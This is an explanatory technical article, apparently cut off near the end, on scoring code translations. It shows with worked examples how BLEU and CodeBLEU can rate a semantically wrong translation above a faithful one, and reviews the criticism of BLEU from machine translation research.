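# BLEU, CodeBLEU and execution checks: finding semantic errors in translated code

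## What counts as a semantic error in translated code

Code translation converts a program from one programming language into another without changing what it does. Organisations mostly do this to move off an old language, and doing it by hand is expensive. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent over 750 million US dollars and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java. Early automatic translators applied hand-written rules, each mapping a construct in one language to a construct in the other. Researchers later trained neural networks to translate code, and most now fine-tune or prompt large language models.

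Scoring a translator involves up to three programs. The source program is the original. The candidate is the translator's output. A reference translation is a version in the target language that the evaluator assumes to be correct, usually because a person wrote it. Reference translations usually come from projects that have already been translated. *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that CodeXGLUE, a popular test collection, has 11,800 pairs of Java and C# functions from open-source projects that began in Java and later moved to C#. A company that needs a million lines of COBOL translated has no reference translation because the work hasn't been done yet.

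A semantic error is a fault that makes the translated program behave differently from the source program on an input for which the source program's behaviour is defined. The source program is the standard, including its bugs, so if a payroll program miscalculates overtime, a faithful translation miscalculates it in the same way.

### Errors that stop a program and errors that don't

Kowalczuk and colleagues compile each candidate, run it on test inputs and sort the outcome into compile error, runtime error (a crash), timeout, wrong output or success. Compile errors can be found without a score because the compiler prints a message and produces no program. A crash or an endless loop is also easy to notice, at least on an input that triggers it. A wrong output is harder to notice because the program runs to the end and returns a value that looks like any other.

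How many errors the compiler catches depends on the target language. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) reports virtually no compile-stage errors in translations into Python, while Go's compiler rejected many candidates only because of unused variables or imports. A misspelt variable name that stops a Java build can go unnoticed in a Python program until that line runs.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common silent errors are. Three evaluators sorted 570 failed translations of single functions by hand and attributed 49.37% to "static semantic errors", 27.46% to logical errors, 18.25% to syntax errors and 4.92% to runtime errors. The name of the largest group can be misleading here, because it mostly holds wrong function signatures, such as a C# function that takes and returns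 an array where the tests expect a list, and a compiler will often catch those. The silent wrong answers are in the logical group. In one translation from Python to C++, an assignment that belonged inside a loop ended up after it. The code compiled but gave wrong results. The 27.46% is probably a little low as a count of such faults, since each failure got only one label and a candidate with both a syntax error and a logical error was labelled a syntax error.

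Fan and colleagues also tested translators on whole classes. The best tool, UniTrans, produced code that compiled 89.39% of the time and passed the tests 24.82% of the time. Many of the failures in this 65-point gap probably aren't silent errors. In a sample of 150 class-level failures from five translators, 53.33% were signature violations, where a class may compile by itself but not match what the tests call. Only 19.33% were logical errors.

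*Kaizen* (2026), a study of parallel programs translated from CUDA to OpenMP, reports more extreme cases. Translations of two programs, *winograd* and *lif*, compiled at rates as high as 0.94 and 1.00, but their correctness was 0.00.

Deterministic translators also make such errors. *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check* (Singavarapu, 2026) describes one that translates C to Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and measures its coverage by counting "holes", the pieces of code it declined to translate. A character literal, a do-while loop and a signature with a variable number of arguments were all translated without a hole but produced wrong results. Because the measure counted only holes, neither these defects nor their repair changed the coverage numbers.

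### Remainders and halves

The remainder operator shows how little it takes. Here is a Python function for a twelve-hour clock, which returns the hour that the clock showed some number of hours ago:

```python
def hour(now, back):
    return (now - back) % 12
```

And here is an obvious Java translation:

```java
static int hour(int now, int back) {
    return (now - back) % 12;
}
```

The Java version compiles, and for `hour(10, 3)` both functions return 7. For `hour(10, 200)` Python returns 2 and Java returns −10.

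In both languages, the dividend *a*, divisor *b*, whole-number quotient *q* and remainder *r* satisfy *a* = *q* × *b* + *r*, but the languages round *q* differently. Dividing −190 by 12 gives about −15.83. Python rounds this down to −16, so the remainder is −190 − (−16 × 12) = 2. Reedy (2017), in *Clarify programming faq*, quotes the reason from Python's documentation, which uses this same clock example: when the divisor is positive, a remainder that is never negative is nearly always more useful. Dickinson (2017) works through the same numbers under the C99 standard, which requires division to discard the fraction, so *q* is −15 and the remainder is −10. Java follows the same rule as C. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) quotes the Java specification's rule that the remainder takes the sign of the dividend. In Python, according to *Binary arithmetic operations*, it takes the sign of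 the divisor.

So the two functions agree whenever `back` is no larger than `now`, and a tester who tries only such values won't find the error. For numbers that fit in an `int`, a correct Java version would call `Math.floorMod(now - back, 12)`, which looks less like the Python than the wrong version does.

Rounding can cause a similar problem. Python 3 rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so `round(2.5)` is 2. Python 2 rounded halves away from zero, so Dickinson (2010), in *r82051*, added a note on the change to Python's release notes. The Open Group's *lround, lroundf, lroundl* page specifies that C's `lround` rounds halves away from zero. Java's `Math.round` rounds them towards positive infinity, a wording that OpenJDK developers chose to replace the vaguer "rounding up". Rabbi and colleagues list both problems, but they group Java with C as typically rounding halves away from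 zero, which for Java is right for 2.5 and wrong for −2.5.

| Operation | Python 3 | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 190 by 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Remainder of −190 by 12 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Round 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Round 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Round −2.5 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

These inputs are common. The average of two whole numbers ends in .5 about half the time, and Python and C round every second positive half differently (0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on). A translated program that rounds such averages would give a wrong result for roughly one pair in four.

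### Equivalence

A translation has a semantic error if it is not equivalent to its source program. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) defines two programs as functionally equivalent if they produce exactly the same output for any given input. *EquiBench* (2025), another test of whether language models can recognise equivalent programs, uses the same definition. An evaluator still has to decide what counts as output, which normally includes return values and printed text but not running time.

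For translation, the definition must be restricted to inputs for which the source program's behaviour is defined. An example is the remainder when the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, is divided by −1. The quotient is one too large for a 32-bit integer. Java still gives a remainder of 0, but the C wording quoted by WG21 (2024), the C++ standards committee, makes the behaviour undefined, which means that the standard sets no requirement for what the program does. A translator from Java to C can therefore commit a semantic error on this input by copying the operator across, while a translator from C to Java can't, because the C program has no defined behaviour to preserve.

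No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, because it could also be used to decide whether any given program P halts on a given input. To find out, we could write a program that runs P on that input and then returns 0, and check whether it is equivalent to a program that only returns 0. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide halting for every program and input, so none can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

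People do still prove that particular pairs of programs are equivalent, but a general-purpose score can't rely on having such a proof. Oza and colleagues point out that a test suite covers a finite part of what may be an infinite range of inputs, so a pass shows only that the programs agree on the inputs tested. A failure is much stronger evidence, because a single input on which the two clock functions differ proves that they are not equivalent.

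### Three ways to score a candidate

The oldest approach is to compare the candidate's text with a reference translation, which for the clock might be the version with `Math.floorMod`. Overlap metrics measure how much of the two match. BLEU, which comes from the translation of human languages, counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens (words, names, operators or punctuation marks). CodeBLEU also compares the two programs' syntax trees (the nested constructs that a parser builds from each program) and data flow (which variables each value comes from). Neither metric runs the code. The wrong clock function would get credit for its correct signature, its `return` and its `now - back`, and lose some for the missing `floorMod`. A correct function that used a different formula would lose credit in the same way.

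An evaluator can instead run the candidate translation on tests with known answers. For example, the Java function fails a test in which `hour(10, 200)` must return 2. Computational accuracy is the share of translations that give the expected outputs on such tests.

The remaining approach, called differential testing, is to run the source program as well. A harness is code that passes the same values of `now` and `back` to the Python and Java functions, compares what they return, and reports every difference. Nobody has to work out by hand that the answer is 2, because the Python function supplies it, so the harness can try thousands of inputs.

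Testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct the oracle. Known answers can serve as the oracle, and so can the running source program. A check that uses the source program is called "reference-free" because it needs no reference translation, but the term can mislead, since the check still relies on the source program as its standard of correct behaviour. If the source program won't run, for example because its compiler or database no longer exists, the check is not available. The two kinds of execution check are also less distinct than they seem, because the known answers in a test suite may themselves come from an earlier run of the source program.

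### What researchers use

Chen and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of neural code translation from 2020 to 2025 and counted their scores. The five most common were these:

| Score | What it measures | Runs the code? | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | n-grams shared with a reference translation | No | 24 |
| CodeBLEU | n-grams, syntax tree and data flow shared with a reference translation | No | 18 |
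| Computational accuracy | Share of translations with the expected outputs | Yes | 17 |
| Exact match | Whether the candidate is identical to the reference translation | No | 10 |
| Pass@k | Whether at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests | Yes | 5 |

BLEU appeared in 42.1% of the studies and computational accuracy in 29.8%. These counts overlap because many studies report several scores, so the 24 studies that used BLEU did not necessarily use it alone. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can score high on text-comparing metrics with code that fails to compile or run correctly.

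Practice seems to have shifted since. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized", though it is referring to the broader field of code generation research. Kowalczuk and colleagues omit overlap scores because these correlate poorly with correct behaviour. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) uses execution as the main measure and CodeBLEU as a complement, but cautions that CodeBLEU doesn't guarantee equivalence. Fan and colleagues also want both kinds of score reported.

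Some studies still rank models by overlap alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation* (Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 on 24 functions in C++, Java, Python and C#, using only BLEU and CodeBLEU. It ranks DeepSeek and Claude highest and advises practitioners on which models and prompts to choose for migrating real software.

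Aljagthami and colleagues report Java-to-C++ BLEU scores of 98.37 for DeepSeek, 50.59 for GPT-4o and 38.48 for Gemini. A baseline called "Naive Copy" gets 66.53, higher than both GPT-4o and Gemini. The paper doesn't explain the baseline, but the name suggests that it returns the Java source unchanged, which a C++ compiler would normally reject. The comparison is rough, because the baseline figures appear to come from an earlier study and may use a different set of functions. Still, a BLEU score of 50.59 could come from a GPT-4o translation that is broken or from one that works but differs in style from the reference. Aljagthami and colleagues ran none of the translations, and list execution-based checks as future work.

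## How to compute BLEU and CodeBLEU for a translated function

BLEU and CodeBLEU are both simple enough to compute by hand for a short function. This C++ function returns the midpoint of two whole numbers:

```cpp
int mid(int lo, int hi) {
    return (lo + hi) / 2;
}
```

Suppose that an evaluator has this Python reference translation:

```python
def mid(lo, hi):
    return (lo + hi) // 2
```

One translator produces candidate A:

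```python
def mid(lo, hi):
    return (lo + hi) / 2
```

Another produces candidate B:

```python
def mid(lo, hi):
    return int((lo + hi) / 2)
```

Candidate A has a semantic error because Python's `/` keeps the fraction that C++ discards. Candidate B discards it with `int`, so it matches the C++. The reference is slightly wrong because `//` rounds down, which gives a different result from C++ when the sum is negative and odd. An evaluator who uses an overlap metric still treats the reference as correct.

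### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 as a cheap alternative to having people rate translations between human languages. It starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the candidate that also occur in the reference translation. BLEU computes this share separately for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, which gives four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄.

BLEU counts each n-gram in the candidate as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues call this clipping. In their example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping reduces *p*₁ from 7/7 to 2/7.

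BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Papineni and colleagues chose the geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the n-grams get longer, so the single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. They limited n-grams to four tokens because scores with that limit agreed best with human ratings, though limits of three and five did about as well.

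Precision alone would reward a candidate for leaving things out. The single line `return (lo + hi) // 2`, without the function header, contains only n-grams from the reference and has four perfect precisions. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* ≤ *r*

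The lone `return` line has 8 tokens and the reference has 16, so BP is *e*^(−1), and BLEU is 0.368. There is no separate penalty for a long candidate, since its extra n-grams already lower the precisions. The whole formula is:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ log *p*₁ + ¼ log *p*₂ + ¼ log *p*₃ + ¼ log *p*₄) = BP × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

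To apply this to `mid`, we first split the code into tokens. With spaces between them, and ignoring the line break, the three versions are:

```text
Reference (16):  def mid ( lo , hi ) : return ( lo + hi ) // 2
A (16):          def mid ( lo , hi ) : return ( lo + hi ) / 2
B (19):          def mid ( lo , hi ) : return int ( ( lo + hi ) / 2 )
```

The next table gives the number of matching n-grams of each length, and every n-gram that fails to match.

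| Length | A: matches | A: failures | B: matches | B: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 16 | `/` | 15 of 19 | `int`, `/`, one `(`, one `)` |
| 2 | 13 of 15 | `) /`, `/ 2` | 12 of 18 | `return int`, `int (`, `( (`, `) /`, `/ 2`, `2 )` |
| 3 | 12 of 14 | `hi ) /`, `) / 2` | 10 of 17 | `: return int`, `return int (`, `int ( (`, `( ( lo`, `hi ) /`, `) / 2`, `/ 2 )` |
| 4 | 11 of 13 | `+ hi ) /`, `hi ) / 2` | 8 of 16 | `) : return int`, `: return int (`, `return int ( (`, `int ( ( lo`, `( ( lo +`, `+ hi ) /`, `hi ) / 2`, `) / 2 )` |

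Clipping costs B two matches in the first row: it has three opening and three closing brackets, and the reference has two of each.

Neither candidate is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for both. The scores are:

- A: ⁴√(15/16 × 13/15 × 12/14 × 11/13) = ⁴√0.5893 = **0.876**
- B: ⁴√(15/19 × 12/18 × 10/17 × 8/16) = ⁴√0.1548 = **0.627**

So the wrong translation, A, scores higher than the faithful one, B, by a quarter of the BLEU scale. The error in A is one token long, while the correct alternative in B adds three tokens, and BLEU doesn't measure which of these changes affects the program's behavior.

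The same error would lower the BLEU score even less in a longer function. If one token in the middle of a 200-token function is wrong, at most one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four fail to match the reference, so the BLEU score is still about 0.987.

### More references and more functions

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare a translation with several references at once, because a sentence usually has many good translations. An n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of the references. Adding references raises scores. In their tests, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

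If the evaluator adds candidate B's own text as a second reference, the scores of both B and A rise to 1. Every n-gram in A that contains `/` occurs in the second reference, and all its other n-grams occur in the first. The closest reference length is still 16, so there is no brevity penalty. A is wrong and identical to neither reference, but it gets a perfect score because BLEU counts n-gram matches from either one, so A can combine the beginning of one reference with the end of the other.

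Papineni and colleagues also meant BLEU to be computed over a whole test set. The evaluator adds up the matches and totals across all the candidates to get four pooled precisions, then takes the fourth root of their product. If A and B were the two outputs in a test set, the pooled precisions would be 30/35, 25/33, 22/31 and 19/29, and BLEU would be 0.741. The average of their separate scores is 0.752. The difference is small here, but a BLEU score reported for a translator could have been computed either way.

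### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU misses what is particular to code: a small set of keywords, a tree structure, and an unambiguous meaning. Their metric is a weighted sum of BLEU and three further parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_weight gives extra weight to keywords, Match_ast compares syntax trees and Match_df compares data flow. The four weights add up to 1.

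**Keyword-weighted tokens.** This part repeats the single-token precision, with the same clipping and brevity penalty, but a keyword counts five times as much as any other token. Each programming language has its own keyword list. In `mid` the Python keywords are `def` and `return`. (`int` is a keyword in C++ but an ordinary name in Python.)

Candidate A has two keywords and 14 other tokens, for a total weight of 2 × 5 + 14 = 24. Only `/` fails to match, so A scores 23/24 = 0.958. Candidate B has a total weight of 2 × 5 + 17 = 27 and loses 4, so it scores 23/27 = 0.852. Operators have the same low weight as brackets and commas, so A's error lowers this part of the score less than it lowers single-token precision.

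**Syntax tree.** Ren and colleagues use the parser tree-sitter, which gives the reference this tree once the leaves are gone:

```text
module
  function_definition
    parameters
    block
      return_statement
        binary_operator               (lo + hi) // 2
          parenthesized_expression
            binary_operator           lo + hi
```

Each of the eight lines is the top of a sub-tree that includes everything indented below it. The score is the share of these sub-trees that also occur in the candidate:

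Match_ast = matching sub-trees ÷ all sub-trees in the reference

Ren and colleagues drop the leaves to compare structure without regard to naming. But the operator symbol is also a leaf, so dropping it reduces both `/` and `//` to `binary_operator`. A therefore has all eight sub-trees and scores 1.

In B, the `return` statement contains a function call where the reference has a `binary_operator`. That changes the `return` statement and the block, function and module that contain it. The parameters, the parenthesised sum, the sum itself and the division still match, so B scores 4/8 = 0.5.

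**Data flow.** The reference has four data-flow items, one for each appearance of a variable:

| Variable | Comes from | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| `lo` as a parameter | nothing earlier | var_0 from nothing |
| `hi` as a parameter | nothing earlier | var_1 from nothing |
| `lo` in the sum | parameter `lo` | var_0 from var_0 |
| `hi` in the sum | parameter `hi` | var_1 from var_1 |

The renaming lets a candidate use different variable names without losing credit. The score is again a share of what the reference contains:

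Match_df = matching data-flow items ÷ all data-flow items in the reference

Candidates A and B both have all four items and score 1. An item records that a value comes from `lo`, but not what arithmetic is done with it.

Ren and colleagues used equal weights of 0.25 in their main experiments but recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which agreed better with programmers' ratings. Either way, A does better on CodeBLEU than on BLEU:

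| Part | A (wrong) | B (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.876 | 0.627 |
| Keyword-weighted tokens | 0.958 | 0.852 |
| Syntax tree | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Data flow | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.959 | 0.745 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.983 | 0.748 |

Two of CodeBLEU's four parts can't detect A's error. They are the parts meant to make it more sensitive to structure and meaning, and the recommended weights give them 80% of the score.

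### Errors that data flow can detect

Data flow helps with a different kind of mistake. Ren and colleagues give an example where a function computes the mean of an array, but the candidate has `return x` where the reference has `return y`. BLEU is 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax-tree score is 100, but the data flows differ because the returned values come from different variables.

Candidate C makes a similar mistake in `mid` by returning `(lo + lo) // 2`. Its precisions are 15/16, 13/15, 11/14 and 9/13, for a BLEU score of 0.815. The weighted token score is 0.958 and the tree score is 1, as for A. But both items about `hi` are missing, so the data-flow score is 2/4. CodeBLEU is 0.818 with equal weights and 0.777 with the recommended weights. These scores are well below A's but still above B's, although B is the only faithful translation of the three.

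This detection is less reliable than the `return x` example suggests. The data-flow part of Microsoft's published CodeBLEU code discards variables that are never used again, then numbers the rest from zero. If the reference function has parameters `x` and `y` and its whole body is `return x`, the code discards `y` and renames `x` to `var_0`. If a candidate has `return y` instead, the code discards `x` and renames `y` to `var_0`. The two data-flow lists are identical, so the candidate gets a full data-flow score even though it returns the wrong parameter.

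The order of the items doesn't matter either, so swapped operands can go unnoticed. The documentation for *CodeBLEU*, an unofficial Python package, compares a function that returns `a + b` with a reference that returns `second + first`, where `first` and `second` are the parameters in that order. The tree and data-flow scores are both 1, which is reasonable for adding numbers. If we change both plus signs to minus signs, every part of the score stays the same, but the functions return results with opposite signs.

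### Checking the arithmetic against public code

That package example is also a useful check on the formulas, because the documentation prints every part of its score. The candidate and the reference have 12 tokens each:

```text
Candidate:  def add ( a , b ) : return a + b
Reference:  def sum ( first , second ) : return second + first
```

Seven single tokens match, along with two pairs, one triple and no run of four. Both keywords, `def` and `return`, match, so the weighted score is (5 + 2 × 5) ÷ (10 + 2 × 5) = 15/20 = 0.75, as the package reports. BLEU would be 0 because *p*₄ is 0, but the package reports 0.1042 because it replaces the zero matches with 0.1, which makes the precisions 7/12, 2/11, 1/10 and 0.1/9. The syntax-tree and data-flow scores are both 1, so CodeBLEU with equal weights is 0.7135, which also matches the package's output.

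These figures are for version 0.8.0, from November 2026. Earlier releases gave the same pair of programs a score of 0.5537 because they computed the keyword-weighted part as 0.1109. A translator could therefore appear to improve by 16 points out of 100 after such an update, even if its output stayed the same. The package's documentation recommends recording the versions of CodeBLEU, tree-sitter and the language grammar with any result.

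Microsoft's own code has a more serious problem with `mid`. Before it parses the programs for the tree comparison, Microsoft's script removes comments, and it uses the rules for Java whatever the language. The comment-removing function appears in Wang (2021), in *remove duplicates*, a change to a code repository that had its own copy of the scripts. For Java it deletes two slashes and everything after them on the line. In Python two slashes are the division operator, so the reference becomes:

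```python
def mid(lo, hi):
    return (lo + hi)
```

The reference tree now has seven sub-trees because the outer `binary_operator` is gone. Candidates A and B contain only one slash, so they keep their division. Both match the parameters, the parenthesised sum and the sum itself, and score 3/7. With the other parts as computed above, the equal-weight totals would be 0.816 for A and 0.727 for B. A loses credit for its operator here only by accident, and B's score falls too.

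The damage can be larger in a longer function, because Microsoft's main script treats each line of its input files as a separate program. A Python function therefore has to be put on one line, and everything after its first `//` is then left out of the tree and data-flow comparisons. This also removes the line breaks and indentation that Python uses to mark blocks, so many functions would no longer be valid Python when parsed. Java and C# use braces and semicolons instead, so they are affected much less.

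### Tokenisation

The hand calculation treated every bracket and comma as a token. Microsoft's main script simply splits at white space, so the result depends on how the code is formatted. If we write `mid` in normal Python style, the reference has only nine tokens:

```text
def | mid(lo, | hi): | return | (lo | + | hi) | // | 2
```

Candidate A also has nine tokens, and its precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6. Candidate B has `int((lo` and `2)` as single tokens, which match nothing in the reference, and its precisions are 6/9, 4/8, 2/7 and 1/6. A's BLEU score falls from 0.876 to 0.751, and B's falls from 0.627 to 0.355. The gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.40, although only the spacing in the programs changed.

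Jiao, Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared translation models in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (2023). BLEU counted `Array.sort()` as one token instead of five, so they put spaces between all tokens before scoring. An evaluator should do the same for both candidates and references, preferably with a tokeniser for the target language, because a careless one could split `//` into two slashes and give A partial credit for its operator.

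### Smoothing

A single function often shares no run of four tokens with its reference, particularly if the translator used different variable names. Its 4-gram precision is then zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, but it is common when you score functions one at a time.

Smoothing replaces the zero with a small value. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, has several smoothing methods. Method 1 adds a small number to the match count when it is zero, and method 2 adds 1 to both the match count and the total. For the `add` and `sum` pair, BLEU is 0 without smoothing, 0.104 with method 1, and 0.230 with method 2 applied to all four precisions.

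The default smoothing method can be hard to discover. Wang's change includes BLEU code adapted from NLTK. According to its comments, a candidate with no matching run of four tokens scores 0, but the code applies smoothing method 1 unless the user chooses another, so it returns a small positive score. Method 1 doesn't change the scores of A and B, which have matches at every length.

### Weights

If a paper reports CodeBLEU without its weights, readers can't be sure what the score measured. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.4 each for the syntax-tree and data-flow matches, but Microsoft's script gives all four components 0.25 by default, and the example for the unofficial package also uses 0.25 for each.

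Moving from equal weights to the recommended ones raises A's score from 0.959 to 0.983, because its mistake affects only the token-based parts. It lowers C's score from 0.818 to 0.777, because C's mistake is in the data flow. B's score barely changes, because its low tree score and perfect data-flow score nearly cancel out. Ren and colleagues tried seven sets of weights, from 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to the ones they recommend. A scores highest and B lowest under both the first and last sets, so none of the seven would rank B, the faithful translation, first.

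Extra code also affects the parts differently. BLEU and the keyword-weighted part divide by what the candidate contains, so unnecessary statements lower them. Match_ast and Match_df divide by what the reference contains. Extra variables don't lower the data-flow score if all the reference's items are still there, and extra statements affect the tree score only by changing the constructs that enclose them. Putting more weight on these two parts therefore reduces CodeBLEU's penalty for extra code.

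### Code that does not parse

A program with a syntax error can avoid a very low CodeBLEU score because Tree-sitter can still produce a syntax tree for it. Ren and colleagues score a Java candidate that lacks its closing brace, uses a variable `c` that it never declares, and has two wrong types. A Java compiler would reject this candidate, but Tree-sitter produces a tree in which 13 of the reference's 21 sub-trees match. The data-flow match is 2 out of 3, and the total CodeBLEU score is 69.73 out of 100.

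Ren and colleagues present this as an improvement on BLEU, which gives the same candidate 75.43. The CodeBLEU score is lower, but not low enough for an evaluator to infer that the program won't compile. Candidate B, which compiles and is correct, scores only about five points higher with the same weights.

When Microsoft's code fails to extract data flow from a candidate, it continues with an empty list, so the candidate loses its data-flow credit but keeps the rest. RUBY, another metric for code, handles such failures by changing what it compares. It starts with the programs' dependency graphs and falls back to their syntax trees, then to their tokens (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022, *Out of the BLEU*).

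A valid reference can also distort the CodeBLEU score if it has no data flow. For example, the function `def zero(): return 0` has no data flow because it has no variables. If every reference in a test set is like this, Microsoft's code prints a warning suggesting that users ignore the data-flow score, but still includes it in the total as 0. An exact copy of the reference then scores 0.75 with equal weights and 0.6 with the recommended ones. In a mixed test set, the code skips such references when it counts data-flow items, so the problem mostly affects people who score functions individually.

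### CrystalBLEU

Any two Python functions are likely to share `def`, `return`, brackets and the sequence `) :`. BLEU gives credit for all of them, even if the functions have nothing to do with each other. Eghbali and Pradel's *CrystalBLEU* (2022) removes this credit. The evaluator counts the n-grams in a large body of code, takes the *k* most common ones as a set *S*, and ignores them when computing each precision:

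*p*ₙ = clipped matches outside *S* ÷ candidate n-grams outside *S*

The rest of the formula is the same as for BLEU. The usage example for *CrystalBLEU*'s software pools n-grams of one to four tokens and ignores the 500 most common. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) uses *k* = 50. The score depends on *k* and on the code used for counting, so both need to be reported.

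Suppose *S* contains these nine n-grams: `def`, `return`, `(`, `)`, `,`, `:`, `) :`, `: return` and `) : return`. Removing them leaves 8 of candidate A's 16 single tokens and 9 of candidate B's 19. In each candidate, 7 of the remaining tokens match.

| Length | A: matches outside *S* | B: matches outside *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| 2 | 11 of 13 | 10 of 16 |
| 3 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 16 |
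| 4 | 11 of 13 | 8 of 16 |
| Score | 0.853 | 0.608 |

Both scores are about 0.02 lower than with ordinary BLEU, and A is still far ahead. Removing common n-grams helps to separate related programs from unrelated ones, but A and B are both closely related to the reference, and most of what they share with it is distinctive, such as `mid` and `lo + hi`. The operator that makes A wrong is still only one of the eight remaining tokens.

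## What machine translation research found wrong with BLEU

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to stand in for human judges, who could take months when developers wanted to test changes to their systems every day. It only had to agree with people on average over a whole test set, not on single translations such as candidates A and B, and they expected it to go wrong on individual sentences. For example, if a system writes "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia", the system loses credit for good English. Papineni and colleagues argued that such accidents cancel out as long as all systems are scored against the same references and several people with different styles wrote them.

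A system-level comparison ranks whole translation systems by their scores over a test set, while an item-level comparison ranks single translations. Papineni and colleagues made claims about BLEU only for system-level comparisons.

### The original test

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" scored English translations of about 500 sentences of Chinese news. Three commercial systems got BLEU scores of 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093 against two references. Two human translators got 0.193 and 0.257, and the one with the lower score was a native speaker of neither language. Twenty judges rated all five translations of 50 of the sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the ten judges who were native English speakers and 0.96 for the ten who were native Chinese speakers. A correlation of 1 would mean that, with BLEU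 plotted against average rating, the points for the three systems and two translators lay exactly on a rising straight line.

The 0.99 correlation is less relevant to wrong meanings, because the English speakers rated only readability and fluency. The sample was also small, with five translators, and both humans scored more than twice as high on BLEU as any machine. With two groups that far apart, the correlation can be high even if the metric ranks the translators within each group badly. BLEU did rank the machines correctly in this test, including the two whose scores were only 0.01 apart. But the Chinese speakers found no clear difference between the two human translators, whose BLEU scores differed by 0.064.

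Papineni and colleagues also checked how many references they needed. When they picked one of four references at random for each news story, the BLEU ranking of the five translators stayed the same. They concluded that one reference per sentence might be enough for a large test set, provided that the references didn't all come from the same translator.

### Equal scores for unequal sentences

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They began with a machine-translated news sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela. It starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends, ungrammatically, "which will to Miami, Florida".

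The sentence has 18 tokens, counting punctuation. Fifteen single tokens match the four references, along with 10 pairs, 5 triples and 3 runs of four. One reference is also 18 tokens long, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score for this sentence alone would be 0.418.

Eighteen tokens form 17 neighbouring pairs, and 7 of these pairs occur in no reference. We can cut the sentence at those seven places without breaking any matching n-gram, because a longer run can match only if every pair inside it matches. That leaves eight pieces, which we can put in any order:

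```text
to Miami , Florida . | when | to the American plane | taken | , | which will | he was | Appeared calm
```

This version is gibberish, but its BLEU score is still 0.418. In general, a sentence with *k* tokens and *b* matching pairs has *k* − 1 − *b* places to cut, which gives *k* − *b* pieces and

(*k* − *b*)! orders.

The eight pieces here can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders. None of these orders scores lower than the original, and a few may score higher if joining two pieces creates a new match.

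The number of possible orders shrinks quickly as translations get closer to a reference. A sentence with only one unmatched pair has two pieces, so it has two orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledged this, but systems at the time produced translations much further from the reference. For some sentences from a leading 2005 system, the researchers counted more than 10⁷³ orders.

Their other objections are harder to resolve with better translation. "When" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" leaves the score unchanged. A good synonym that no reference uses gets no credit either. BLEU also weights every token equally, so leaving out a word that carries the meaning lowers the score no more than leaving out "the" in the same position.

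Extra references help with synonyms, but they also let a candidate combine wording from different references, as candidate A did when it scored 1 against two references. Callison-Burch and colleagues built a sentence containing "would take carry him", in which "take" and "carry" are two references' translations of the same original word. The sentence has as many matches of each length as the real machine translation, so it gets the same score.

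No translation system would produce most of these sentences. The argument is that people would not find thousands of variants with the same score equally good, so BLEU scores must not reflect some differences in quality. That doesn't show whether the problem affects rankings of real systems, but Callison-Burch and colleagues looked at two cases where it seemed to.

### Two misjudged systems

NIST, the US standards institute, included Arabic-to-English translation in its 2005 machine translation evaluation. Judges rated each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, or how much of a reference translation's meaning it expressed. The entry that ranked first in the human ratings ranked sixth on BLEU.

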